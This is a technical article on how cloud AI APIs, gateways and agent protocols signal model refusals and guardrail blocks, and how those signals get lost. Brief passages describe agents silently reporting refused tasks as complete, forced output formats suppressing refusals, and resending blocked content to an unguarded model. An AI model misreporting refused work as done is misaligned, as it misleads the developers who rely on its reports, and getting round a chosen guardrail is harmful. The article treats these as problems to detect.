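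The stop reason `guardrail_intervened` doesn't always mean a refusal. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* (November 2026), it also appears when a guardrail masks personal details and returns an answer that is complete except for placeholders such as `{NAME}`. Only the trace shows which happened, by giving the action as `ANONYMIZED` or `BLOCKED`. The trace also contains the original details, so customers who mask data for privacy have to handle that data to find out that masking happened. AWS advises them to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of ordinary logs.

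The model vendor's refusal has a different stop reason. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of AWS and Anthropic services, tested Claude Fable 5 through Converse the day after its launch. In Classmethod's *I tried out Claude Fable 5* (2026), a request that set off Anthropic's safeguards returned this:

```json
{
  "output": { "message": { "role": "assistant", "content": [] } },
  "stopReason": "content_filtered",
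  "usage": { "inputTokens": 0, "outputTokens": 0, "totalTokens": 0 }
}
```

The Converse response in the June test contained no message, category or trace. For the newer Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* (November 2026) documents a "refusal" stop reason with a `stop_details` object that holds the category, as in Anthropic's own API. Converse evidently dropped the category when it converted Anthropic's response to the common format, though this was one test on one model and the result may have changed since. AWS also warns that Fable 5.1 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, so a Bedrock application with a guardrail should expect both refusal and guardrail stop reasons.

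The museum's cases compare as follows, with the vendor's refusal on Bedrock added:

| What happened | Main signal | Category | Rating | Setting that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google blocked the prompt | `blockReason` | No | No | No |
| Google blocked the answer | `finishReason` "SAFETY" | Yes | Probability and severity | No |
| Azure blocked the prompt | HTTP 400, code "content_filter" | Not in the sample error | Not in the sample error | No |
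| Azure blocked the answer | `finish_reason` "content_filter" | With annotations | Severity | No |
| A Bedrock guardrail blocked either one | `stopReason` "guardrail_intervened" | With the trace | Confidence | With the trace |
| The model vendor refused, through Converse | `stopReason` "content_filtered" | No | No | No |

### Answers that no filter checked

An unblocked response may have passed the filter or may never have been checked. When Gemini's filters are off, Google returns no ratings. The `BLOCK_NONE` setting returns ratings without blocking, but Google doesn't offer it to every customer.

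If Azure's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns status 200 with an ordinary finish reason. The only sign is an error with the code `content_filter_error` inside an object called `content_filter_result`. The normal ratings are in `content_filter_results`, so code that reads only the plural name will miss the error.

Bedrock's gaps matter most for agents. A guardrail attached to a Converse request doesn't check tool results, tool definitions, or the arguments the model writes when calling tools, so a hateful web page could reach the model as a tool result without triggering the guardrail. Customers can also mark part of a message for checking, and the guardrail may then skip the rest. The trace reports how many characters the guardrail checked out of the total (39 of 72 in AWS's sample), so a program can log how much of the text the verdict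 covers.

### Whose rule blocked the request

The remedy depends on who set the rule. If the museum's own threshold stopped the leaflet, a staff member who knows that the collection is historical can loosen the hate filter for this job. If the rule belongs to the model vendor, the museum has no such setting and must reword the request, ask the vendor for help or write that summary by hand. A program that misidentifies who set the rule may waste time or, worse, resend the leaflet to a model without the guardrail, bypassing a rule that the museum chose.

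Of the three, Amazon Bedrock most clearly separates blocks by the customer's guardrail from filtering on the model's side, giving each its own stop reason. Google's finish reasons distinguish adjustable filters from fixed ones. Azure returns "content_filter" for both customer and model-side filtering. According to Microsoft, as of June 2026 a block on an Azure agent could come from a guardrail the customer assigned to the agent, the one on the underlying model deployment, or Microsoft's default. The documented annotations give the category, the severity and whether the filter acted, but not the guardrail's name.

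Customers can look up their own settings. On Azure, an administrator can find the guardrail's name in a minute, in the deployment's `raiPolicyName` property. But the orchestrator that receives the block may have no access to the account's settings, and someone may have changed them by the time a person investigates. At a large customer, a security department may own the guardrail, and the archivists who run into it may not know that it exists. Bedrock's trace files each assessment under the guardrail's identifier, so the archivists could at least quote that when they ask.

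Default settings make it harder to say who owns a rule. Microsoft blocks at medium severity by default, but the customer can change that threshold. If nobody at the museum ever changed it, it isn't obvious whether the rule is Microsoft's or the museum's. For the program that has to act on the refusal, who can change the rule matters more than who wrote it, so a signal that identified who can change it would also work for untouched defaults.

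## Refusals that arrive as ordinary text

Cloud filters usually mark a blocked request with a stop reason or an error code, but often neither one marks a refusal by the model itself. For example, if a subagent's request to test a login form passes every classifier and the model replies "I can't help with that," the API returns status 200, a normal stop reason and that one sentence of text.

The stop reason correctly shows that the model ended its turn, but not whether it refused. A model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends its turn, and it produces the same marker after an apology as after a working test. Either the provider has to label refusals, or the receiving program has to detect them from the text.

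A program that does neither can report work that was not done. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent may fail silently and report the task complete. In the login example, the developer would wrongly be told that the password form had been checked.

### OpenAI's null refusal field

OpenAI's `refusal` field is meant for the model's own refusals, but developers have found it empty when the model had plainly refused. In *The refusal in the API is always null*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted a response from August 2024. The application turned users' text into prompts for a video generator, and the test input asked how to build a bomb. The model, GPT-4o mini, put its refusal where an answer would go:

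```json
{
  "message": {
    "content": "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that.",
    "refusal": null
  },
  "finish_reason": "stop"
}
```

Other forum members replied that the field matters only when the developer has asked for JSON. A second thread, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, contains the same complaint. One participant quoted OpenAI's description, in which the field shows whether the model produced a refusal "instead of output matching the schema", and took it to apply to every call. The phrase "matching the schema" suggests the narrower reading, since an ordinary call has no schema to match. But ordinary responses include the field too, and a developer who sees it there will naturally assume it works.

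Both threads concern GPT-4o models from 2024, so the test would need to be repeated on newer models. Until then, text in the refusal field is good evidence that the model refused, but a null value is hardly evidence either way.

### Refusals inside a valid record

Asking for JSON doesn't fully solve the problem, and it can hide the refusal better. If the only field in a strict schema (the enforced output template) is a whole number, the model has nowhere to write an apology. A participant in the second thread tried a prompt the model wouldn't follow with such a schema, and got this:

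```json
{
  "content": "{\"word_count\":0}",
  "refusal": null
}
```

Zero is a valid word count, so a database would store the refusal as an empty document. When the schema had a text field, the model put the apology there. In the same thread, a test with a later GPT-4o model worked correctly, returning null `content` and the apology in `refusal`. So the `refusal` field can work under a schema, but the thread doesn't establish when it will.

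A forced format may also stop a model from refusing at all. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity on two small open models, and attributed the loss of refusals to the format, not the subject. A JSON schema restricts the output less than a choice of letters does, so the effect may be weaker there. One developer in the first thread, testing refusal-handling code, asked for a JSON summary of a text on bomb-making and received a complete record, including keywords. That may not have been a suppressed refusal, though, as another member argued that the model was only summarizing the text, not instructing anyone.

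The simplest remedy is to include a way to decline in the schema. The same member suggested adding a policy-violation field. This approach would also help with refusals unrelated to safety. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a developer wanted the model to refuse when an image contained nothing to extract, which OpenAI's field didn't provide for. A `status` field with values such as "done", "declined" and "no_data" would cover both cases. The drawback is that the model also fills in this field, and the threads contain no data on how often it does so correctly.

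### Answers that refuse in part

OpenAI has trained its newer models to give responses that fall between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Under the older approach, the model learned to judge the request and then comply fully or refuse outright. The paper shows how brittle this was with two requests for the same technical details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one.

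Safe-completion training judges the output. The model first learns from examples of three response modes: a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for better outputs, then refines the behaviour. The reward is

*r = h × s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. To take invented numbers, a fully helpful but clearly unsafe answer earns 1 × 0 = 0. A bare apology might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe answer that helps with part of the task 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative, so the model has a reason to offer something besides "I can't help with that."

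GPT-5 declined to give currents or resistances when asked the neutral question. It listed the relevant fire-safety standards, suggested getting the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

This seems to have been an improvement for users. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other in 30%. But GPT-5's reply is now harder for a program to classify, because it is both a refusal and a partly useful answer. OpenAI's documented fields don't record which of the three modes the model chose.

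Researchers who label responses don't agree on what counts as a refusal either. Suppose the model gives the login-form subagent general advice on testing password forms and leaves out the test input without saying so. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) doesn't count this as a refusal, because the model never states that it won't do the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an on-topic answer to a harmful request as a refusal if it leaves out the usable specifics. Now suppose the model says it can't help and then writes the test anyway. *Which Words a Model Fears* counts that as a refusal, but *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used open classifier, counts it as compliance.

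People also find partial refusals hard to identify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted responses into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. Their agreement was 97% for refusals but 49% for partial refusals. The automatic classifier had F1 scores of about 98% on refusals and 53 to 55% on partial refusals. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items that the classifier finds. Partial refusals made up a tenth of the sample, which consisted mostly of responses to hostile prompts. They may become more common, because later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers models away from bare refusals and towards explanations and alternatives.

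An orchestrator can sometimes avoid having to define a refusal by checking the work. If a subagent was supposed to write a test, the orchestrator can check whether the test file exists and runs. This wouldn't show why the test is missing, but it would catch a partial answer that every text detector failed to flag. Summaries and advice are harder to check this way.

### Keyword lists and trained classifiers

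When a program can't check the output directly, it has to examine the text, and the simplest way is to search for phrases typical of refusals. Campbell and colleagues did this in a study of 2,390 requests that student teams made during a cyber defence competition. Their detector flagged a response if it matched any of a set of patterns, such as "I can't help", "violates safety guidelines" or "could be used for".

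The last of these shows how keywords can flag answers that aren't refusals. An honest explanation of a suspicious script will often mention what it could be used for. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then goes on to help. Keywords also miss refusals that avoid the usual phrases. Campbell and colleagues define a third type of refusal, generic guidance without actionable detail, which need not match any of their patterns.

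To check the detector, three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and took the majority view. The detector agreed with them 80% of the time. It flagged 50% of the responses, while the humans counted 35% as refusals. These three figures are enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | Humans: refusal | Humans: answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector: refusal** | 65 | 35 |
| **Detector: answer** | 5 | 95 |

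So the detector missed 5 of 70 refusals and raised a false alarm on 35 of 130 answers.

A classifier trained on labelled refusals does better. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on about 87,000 examples, including answers with caveats and warnings, which had confused an earlier version. They tested it on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, and on a larger set of their own that included many attempts to trick the model:

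| Detector | F1 on XSTest responses | F1 on WildGuard's own test set |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Llama Guard 2, a harm filter | 64.1 | 53.8 |
| WildGuard | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 98.1 | 92.4 |

The harm filter's low score matters because a team might hope to reuse the safety ratings it already gets from a cloud provider. Rao and colleagues give the example of the question "How to kill a Python process?" Correct instructions are harmless, but so is a refusal that mistakes the question for one about violence, so a harm rating can't tell them apart.

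The gap between the detectors looked smaller in one later comparison. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of XSTest responses and phrase matching on 90.0%. Both figures are probably too high, because the comparison excluded responses on which the human annotators disagreed, which were mostly partial answers.

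### A second model as judge

A general-purpose model can also check whether the response is a refusal. This needs no training data, and the instructions can state how to treat partial answers. It requires an extra model call for every response checked.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses this method. The researchers had models edit human-written texts, some of them hateful, and the models sometimes returned a refusal instead of an edit. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each output twice, and the researchers removed any output it flagged as a refusal at least once. This rule catches more refusals than a single reading would, and also produces more false alarms. It suits a study that can lose a few good texts, but an orchestrator that stops a subtask at every flagged output may prefer to require two flags.

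*Think Before Refusal* (2025) warns that a model used as a judge may itself refuse when the text sounds dangerous. The paper instead used a keyword search followed by human review, which is too slow for an agent that needs an answer within a second. A program that uses a judge should at least treat any reply from it other than "yes" or "no" as unknown.

### Refusal tokens

Detectors try to infer from a response's text whether the model refused. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) instead trained the model to mark each response at the start. The training data had one special token in front of every refusal and a different one in front of every answer, and the model learned to generate the right token before the matching response.

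A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the refusal token. Without retraining the model, a developer can set a threshold *T* and have it refuse whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds *T*. A lower threshold makes the model refuse more often.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 borderline questions that deserved an answer. They tested it on 1,379 questions, 1,000 of which it should have refused. With no threshold set, adding the tokens raised F1 for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940. They also tried separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, only one of which concerned safety. The others included incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal feelings. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two kinds made the model refuse more of those questions but barely changed how many borderline questions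 it refused. With a single token for all refusals, the same threshold roughly doubled refusals of borderline questions, to 23%.

The token doesn't always match the response that follows it. After the refusal token, a judge model labelled 1,019 responses as refusals and 29 as answers. After the answer token, it labelled 277 as answers and 46 as refusals. In many of the 29, the model said it had no personal opinions and then answered the question, so the dispute about partial answers applies here too. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on only about 91% of a sample of 150.

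A refusal token is useful as a machine-readable signal because the model generates it before any text. A provider could remove the token from the text and copy it into a response field, along with the kind of refusal. Jain and colleagues caution that API users should not have access to the answering token, because an attacker could insert it to push the model to comply. Developers who call a commercial model can't add these tokens themselves, because the model has to be trained to use them.

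Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) later tried to get the same early warning without retraining. In *Do Stop Me Now*, they compared the probabilities for the first token of a reply with those from about 3,000 sample chats. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.987 for refusals by GPT-4o, even though that API returns only the 20 most likely tokens. That figure needs some care because they labelled a chat as a refusal if its prompt was harmful, without checking whether the model had refused. Some harmless requests also landed near the refusals, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, so the method seems to detect that the model is about to decline, but not why.

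Models refuse less consistently when a developer raises the temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a reply's opening words to reduce this problem. The system first lets the model begin its most likely reply and compares the opening with a list of known refusal phrases for that model. If the opening matches, the system keeps that reply. Otherwise it discards the attempt and generates normally. Across seven open models at a high temperature, this preserved 98.3% of refusals, compared with 91.9% without it, and added 2 to 4% to the typical response time for answers. A company that hosts its own model could pass the result of this check to the calling program with almost no extra computation. Both methods depend on the refusal appearing at the start, so they could miss a reply that begins with useful advice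 and omits the important part at the end.

### Counting the errors in 10,000 responses

Published error rates can look better than they are, because test sets contain far more refusals than ordinary traffic does. Take 10,000 responses with a refusal rate of 2%, which means 200 refusals and 9,800 answers. Applying the keyword detector's error rates from the hand-labelled sample gives

- missed refusals: 200 × 5/70 ≈ 14
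- false alarms: 9,800 × 35/130 ≈ 2,638

The detector would catch 186 refusals and bury them among 2,638 ordinary answers. Only about one flag in fifteen would be right.

Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 responses as a random sample, but their detector flagged half of the sample and only 12.2% of all the conversations. A random sample would have contained about 24 flagged responses, not 100. They may have picked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, which would be a sensible way to check a detector. If so, 65% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones are refusals, and these rates have to be weighted by each group's share of the whole dataset. The detector would then miss about 36% of refusals and wrongly flag about 5% of answers.

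The table includes both readings, along with the refusal token, using the judge's labels as the truth:

| Detector | Refusals caught | Refusals missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, if the sample was random | 186 | 14 | 2,638 | 7% |
| Keywords, if the sample was balanced | 129 | 71 | 476 | 21% |
| Refusal token | 191 | 9 | 929 | 17% |

The token would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use, such as customer service, because many of the answerable questions in that test were chosen to resemble ones the model should refuse. Even so, if 200 of 10,000 responses are refusals, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the answers would raise 98 false alarms, about one for every two real refusals.

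A flag from a text detector is therefore better used to trigger a closer check than to stop a subtask. A program could run the keyword search on every response and send only the flagged ones to a judge model. On the first reading of the keyword results, the judge would process 2,824 responses instead of 10,000. It could remove most of the false alarms, but it would not catch the refusals that the keywords missed, which number 14 on the first reading and 71 on the second.

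## What is lost when refusal signals are translated

A provider's own signal is more reliable than a detector that searches the text, but it helps only if it reaches the program that has to act on it. It often passes through other software first, and every layer has its own list of reasons a model can stop. Anthropic documents seven and Bedrock's Converse API nine. Google defines at least 20 for Gemini, according to datashaman, a contributor to Prism, a library for calling several vendors' models. Software that combines vendors has to convert these to a single list, and if that list is shorter, unrelated events end up with the same value.

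Without the conversion, an application that used four vendors would need four sets of checks, and new checks whenever a vendor added a value. But a program that reads only the converted value may not be able to determine what happened.

### Gemini's finish reasons in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that presents every vendor's models in OpenAI's format. According to LiteLLM's *Output*, an undated documentation page, it converts each vendor's finish reason to "stop", "length", "tool_calls", "function_call" or "content_filter". For Gemini, its code and documentation give these conversions, among others:

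| Gemini's reason | What happened | LiteLLM's value |
|---|---|---|
| `STOP` | The model finished | "stop" |
| `FINISH_REASON_UNSPECIFIED` | Unknown | "stop" |
| `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` | The model wrote an invalid tool call | "stop" |
| `MAX_TOKENS` | The answer reached its length cap | "length" |
| `SAFETY` | A safety filter stopped the answer | "content_filter" |
| `BLOCKLIST` | The answer used a term on a blocklist | "content_filter" |
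| `RECITATION` | The answer contained unauthorized citations | "content_filter" |
| `LANGUAGE` | Gemini doesn't support the language | "content_filter" |
| `OTHER` | Any other reason | "content_filter" |

According to GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, the documentation of a third-party library, `LANGUAGE` means an unsupported language, which has nothing to do with safety. `OTHER` may not be related to safety either. A team that used "content_filter" to compare refusal rates across languages could conclude that Gemini is stricter in the languages it handles worst.

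The values that become "stop" are more troublesome, because a program normally treats "stop" as success. An agent that made an invalid tool call appears to have finished its turn. An unspecified reason also becomes "stop" because OpenAI's format has no equivalent, according to a comment in the code.

LiteLLM keeps the original value in a separate field, `native_finish_reason`, whenever it differs from the converted one. Reading it takes three lines:

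```python
choice = response.choices[0]
fields = getattr(choice, "provider_specific_fields", None) or {}
reason = fields.get("native_finish_reason") or choice.finish_reason
```

The native field preserves the vendor's original value but not necessarily the details that came with it. Anthropic's "refusal" isn't one of LiteLLM's five values, so the gateway has to convert it, presumably to "content_filter". The native field would then contain "refusal", but LiteLLM's page doesn't mention `stop_details`, where Anthropic puts the refusal's category. A developer who needs the category can log a real refusal to check whether it comes through.

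Some signals go through a second conversion. One agent toolkit that takes its input from LiteLLM recognizes the same five values and turns anything else into Gemini's `OTHER`. Even if a gateway passed "refusal" through unchanged, that toolkit would still turn it into `OTHER`.

### A null field that caused an error

Vendors also imitate each other's formats directly. Google offers an endpoint that accepts requests written for OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so a developer can switch to Gemini by changing an address and a key. In *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, a developer found that the endpoint failed on a null refusal field.

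The conversation was harmless. The user wrote "hello", Gemini 2.5 Flash replied, and the user asked "how are you". To continue a conversation, a program sends back the earlier messages, and OpenAI's Java library wrote the model's previous reply with an explicit null:

```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": "Hello! How can I help you today?",
  "refusal": null
}
```

Google's endpoint rejected the request with a 400 error because the refusal field was null and the endpoint required a string. In OpenAI's format, this field is normally null when the model has not refused. Azure also returns a 400 error when it blocks a prompt, and a program that treated every 400 as a refusal would have recorded "how are you" as a policy violation.

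The developer could avoid the error by deleting the field or setting it to an empty string. Deleting it is safer, since code that tests only for null would treat an empty string as a refusal. Google's staff suggested converting the message in a way that drops the field and later passed the report to the responsible team, but the thread ends without a fix.

### Inspect keeps the details

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, maintains Inspect, an open-source tool for running such tests. Inspect also converts an Anthropic refusal to "content_filter". According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, which is undated but covers Anthropic's 2026 models, it copies the details alongside the new value:

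```json
{
  "stop_reason": "content_filter",
  "stop_details": {
    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "bio",
    "explanation": "..."
  }
}
```

Inspect reserves the type "refusal" for classifier refusals, so an evaluator can separate them from anything else with the same stop reason. It also has a `categories` field, which lists every policy area the request triggered. The conversion therefore loses very little information, which suggests that most losses elsewhere come from how people wrote the converter, not from the shorter list of stop reasons.

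If another Claude model answers the refused request, Anthropic's API omits the category of the refusal, so Inspect can record only which model declined and which one answered.

### Refusals in agent protocols

An agent that receives a refusal has to report it to whatever gave it the task. Open protocols define what the report can contain. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects an application such as a code editor to a coding agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, which can themselves be agents.

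ACP has an explicit refusal. In version 1, which Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Turn* describes, the agent answers each prompt with a stop reason, and the response to a refused prompt looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": { "stopReason": "refusal" }
}
```

Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) keeps the value but sends it in a later status update, according to the protocol's *Prompt Lifecycle*. Both versions define the value as the agent refusing to continue. The protocol has no field for a refusal category or for whether a provider's classifier made the decision. Many ACP objects have a `_meta` field for extra information, but the protocol forbids software to assume anything about its contents, so a category placed there would work only between programs whose developers had agreed on it.

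Under the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) schema, after a refusal the agent leaves the refused prompt and everything after it out of the next prompt, and the editor should make this visible. This removes the offending text only if it was in the latest prompt. The Zed editor originally cut the conversation back after every refusal. A later change, *Handle model refusal in ACP threads*, made it distinguish a refused user prompt from a refused tool call, a distinction the stop reason alone doesn't make.

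A2A has a task state called "rejected". Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines it as the agent's decision not to perform the task, made either at the start or later, when the agent "can't or won't proceed". This covers both inability and refusal, and developers have interpreted it differently. The docs.rs documentation for one Rust library gives a policy violation as its example, while *Task lifecycle*, from the healthcare agent provider Corti, uses the state for customers who have run out of credits and for agents with an invalid configuration. An orchestrator that works with both kinds of agent can't treat "rejected" as a safety refusal without reading the accompanying message.

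Corti's agents also lose the "rejected" state in one of the two interfaces through which Corti offers the same service. That interface converts "rejected" to "failed" and adds a descriptive message, so code that checks only the state would treat a rejection as a breakdown.

A rejected task is final, so the orchestrator can't resume it. A2A's definition doesn't specify whether the orchestrator may submit the same work as a new task. If an agent needs an answer from the user before it gives up, it can use another A2A state, "input required", which keeps the task open.

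MCP has no refusal signal. Its July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) divides failures into protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and tool execution errors, which the tool returns with `isError` set to true. A refusal fits neither category well, because protocol errors concern the form of the request, and tool execution errors are meant to help a model "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters", as it might after entering a date in the wrong format.

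In MCP's TypeScript toolkit, the choice also determines whether the refusal reaches the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model never receives a protocol error, but it receives a tool error as text, which is "the only thing the model has to work with". A tool's author could write that the provider declined the request and that rewording won't help, and could also attach a structured record for the calling program. But the protocol requires neither, and if the tool's code crashes, the toolkit automatically turns the crash message into a tool error.

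| Protocol | How an agent reports a refusal | What it can convey about the reason | What it implies about a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | Stop reason "refusal" | Nothing standard | Later prompts leave out the refused one |
| A2A | Task state "rejected" | A free-text message | The task can't resume, but a new one isn't ruled out |
| MCP | No dedicated signal, usually `isError` | Text, or a record that the tool's author designs | Errors are for correcting and retrying |

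### A biology refusal across three hops

Suppose a university team uses agents to review vaccine research. An orchestrator calls a subagent as an MCP tool to summarize how each study grew its virus samples. The subagent calls Claude through LiteLLM.

Anthropic's classifier flags the request and returns the stop reason "refusal" with the category "bio". LiteLLM passes on "content_filter". The subagent's code expects "stop", so it raises an exception, and MCP's software packages the exception for the orchestrator:

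```json
{
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Model call ended: content_filter" }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

| Received by | What arrives | Who decided | Category | Retry advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Stop reason "refusal" and `stop_details` | Yes, the provider's classifier | Yes, "bio" | Partly, in fields for developers who use fallback |
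| Subagent | "content_filter", with "refusal" in the native field | Only if the code reads the native field | Not in any documented field | No |
| Orchestrator | An error with one sentence of text | No | No | Misleading, since tool errors invite another attempt |

By the last hop, the retry advice is wrong. Another attempt on the same model will probably fail too, but the orchestrator's model has received the kind of error that, under MCP, is meant for self-correction, so it may well rephrase the task and send it again.

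A different protocol would change which details survive. Over ACP, the orchestrator would at least receive a refusal, but one attributed to the subagent. Over A2A, the details it received would depend on whether the subagent's developer chose "rejected" or "failed" and what they wrote in the message.

The largest loss in this example happens in the subagent, where the code ignored the native field even though it was available. The subagent's developer could fix that part by reading the field and writing a more informative error message. Recovering the category might require a change to the gateway.

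### Refusals treated as crashes

Programs usually retry after a crash. If the gateway, the subagent and the orchestrator in the vaccine example each treated the refusal as a crash and made up to three attempts, one declined summary could produce as many as 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If the vendor records flagged activity, as OpenAI does, those repeats might count against the customer.

Libraries have made this mistake in their own code. Prism recognizes ten of Gemini's finish reasons. It maps the rest, including the one for images blocked for safety, to "Other" and then raises an exception. datashaman proposed adding Google's original value to the error message, which would help a person reading the log. LiteLLM raised an error when OpenAI ended a stream with "content_filter" until *fix(utils.py): don't raise error on openai content filter during streaming* made it pass the value on.

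Inspect makes the same conversion when an MCP server uses it to request text from a model. If the model refuses, the server receives an MCP error, just as it would if the test had exceeded a limit. These cases call for quite different responses, but the server may be unable to distinguish them.

Sometimes people want a refusal to look like an error. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, has a `fail_on_refusal` setting that stops a test item with a message naming the model and the refusal category, so that evaluators notice the refusal. But Inspect's retry settings then treat the refusal like any other error and may run the item again.

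### Refusals treated as empty successes

When software doesn't raise an error for a refusal, the refusal can go unnoticed in the results. The vaccine review would then lack one study's methods, and a reader might assume the study hadn't reported any.

Code that checks for refusals can still fail to pass them on to its caller. In March 2026, Anthropic's guide to its agent toolkit included a sample function that checks the stop reason and, if it is "refusal", prints a request to revise the prompt and returns `None`, Python's empty value. The printed message may help a developer who is watching the screen, but an orchestrator that calls the function can't distinguish a refusal by the return value, because the function also returns `None` when the agent produces no final result.

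Evaluations can count a refusal as a wrong answer. By default, Inspect scores a refused item like any other, and it typically gets zero. Suppose a model attempts 180 tasks and solves 120, and another 20 are refused. Its score is 120/200, or 60%, although it solved 67% of the tasks it was allowed to attempt. The 60% describes the model with its safeguards, while the 67% is closer to what the model can do. An evaluator who doesn't know about the 20 refusals will probably report 60% as the model's capability.

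Setting `fail_on_refusal` doesn't always prevent this. Inspect can run third-party agents, and an agent that runs in Inspect's own process and catches every exception around its model calls will suppress the refusal error too. Agents in Inspect's sandbox can't suppress it this way, because Inspect fails the item however they handle the error.

### The customer's filter treated as the vendor's judgement

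Suppose the museum with the propaganda leaflets now calls all its models through LiteLLM, including those behind its Bedrock guardrail. Neither of Bedrock's two stop reasons for blocked content is on LiteLLM's list, so the gateway presumably translates both to "content_filter". The museum then can't tell from that value whether its own rule or the model vendor's blocked the content.

The museum's staff could easily conclude that the vendor objects to historical material. They might complain to the vendor, or move the work to another model without realizing that their own guardrail won't cover it there.

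Reading the native value would restore Bedrock's distinction but would help less with Gemini. `SAFETY` doesn't show who set the threshold, and Google Cloud defines `BLOCKLIST` as a match with "the terminology blocklist" without identifying who maintains the list. For those values, the museum would have to check its own settings before blaming Google.

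## Retrying a refused request on another model

Once a program detects that a provider has declined a request, it can change the prompt, try another model, ask a person to apply for approved access, or stop. In the login-form example, any of the four could be right. Changing the prompt may be enough if the subagent included an alarming passage from a bug report that it didn't need. A less capable model might write the test just as well, or the developer might qualify for a security programme. If the form belongs to somebody else, the program should stop.

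The signal narrows the choice. As of November 2026, the vendors' documentation supports roughly these responses:

| Signal | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, `"reasoning_extraction"` | Change the prompt |
| Anthropic, any other category or null | Try a permitted model, seek approved access or stop |
| A refusal in the model's own text | Clarify the request or stop |
| OpenAI, `cyber_policy` | Stop, and contact support if the block seems mistaken |
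| OpenAI, "identifier blocked" | Stop sending that user's requests |
| OpenAI, `misalignment_policy_violation` | Stop and show a person what the agent did |

Changing the prompt is legitimate when the change removes something the task doesn't need. In July 2026 OpenAI advised users to narrow the request, include only necessary context and aim for a defensive result. It added that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it allowed.

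Approved access takes longer, and a program can't obtain it alone. OpenAI said in November 2026 that individual applicants to Daybreak, its access programme for security work, need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approval covers only systems that the applicant owns or has permission to test. OpenAI also forbids customers to extend it to outside users, so a company that sells a coding agent can't use its own approval to reduce refusals for its customers.

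Retrying a refused request on a second model takes one more API call. The program can make that call without determining which passage triggered the filter or whether the filter was right.

### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

A developer turns on fallback by adding a parameter to the request. This is the simplest form in Anthropic's documentation of November 2026:

```python
response = client.beta.messages.create(
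    model="claude-fable-5",
    max_tokens=1024,
    messages=messages,
    fallbacks="default",
    betas=["server-side-fallback-2026-07-01"],
)
```

The last value opts in to a beta feature. The API runs the request on Claude Fable 5 first. If a safety classifier declines it, the API runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that refusal category. The developer's program makes one call and gets one response. If Anthropic recommends no model for the category, the program receives the refusal.

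Only a classifier refusal starts the retry on another model. If Fable 5 is overloaded or the customer has reached a rate limit, the API returns the usual error. A refusal that Fable 5 writes itself doesn't start the retry either, so the login-form subagent could get a fallback answer to one security question and "I can't help with that" to the next.

If Opus 4.8 answers after Fable 5 has declined a cyber request, the response contains these fields, along with its usage figures:

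| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `model` | The model that answered, Opus 4.8 |
| `content`, first block | A block of type "fallback", with the model that declined in `from`, the one that answered in `to`, and the category "cyber" in `trigger` |
| `content`, second block | The text of the answer |
| `stop_reason` | "end_turn", the value for a normal finish |
| `stop_details` | Null |

A program that checks only the last two fields won't find a refusal, because the refusal is recorded in the fallback block. Code that copies only the text out of `content` will discard that block.

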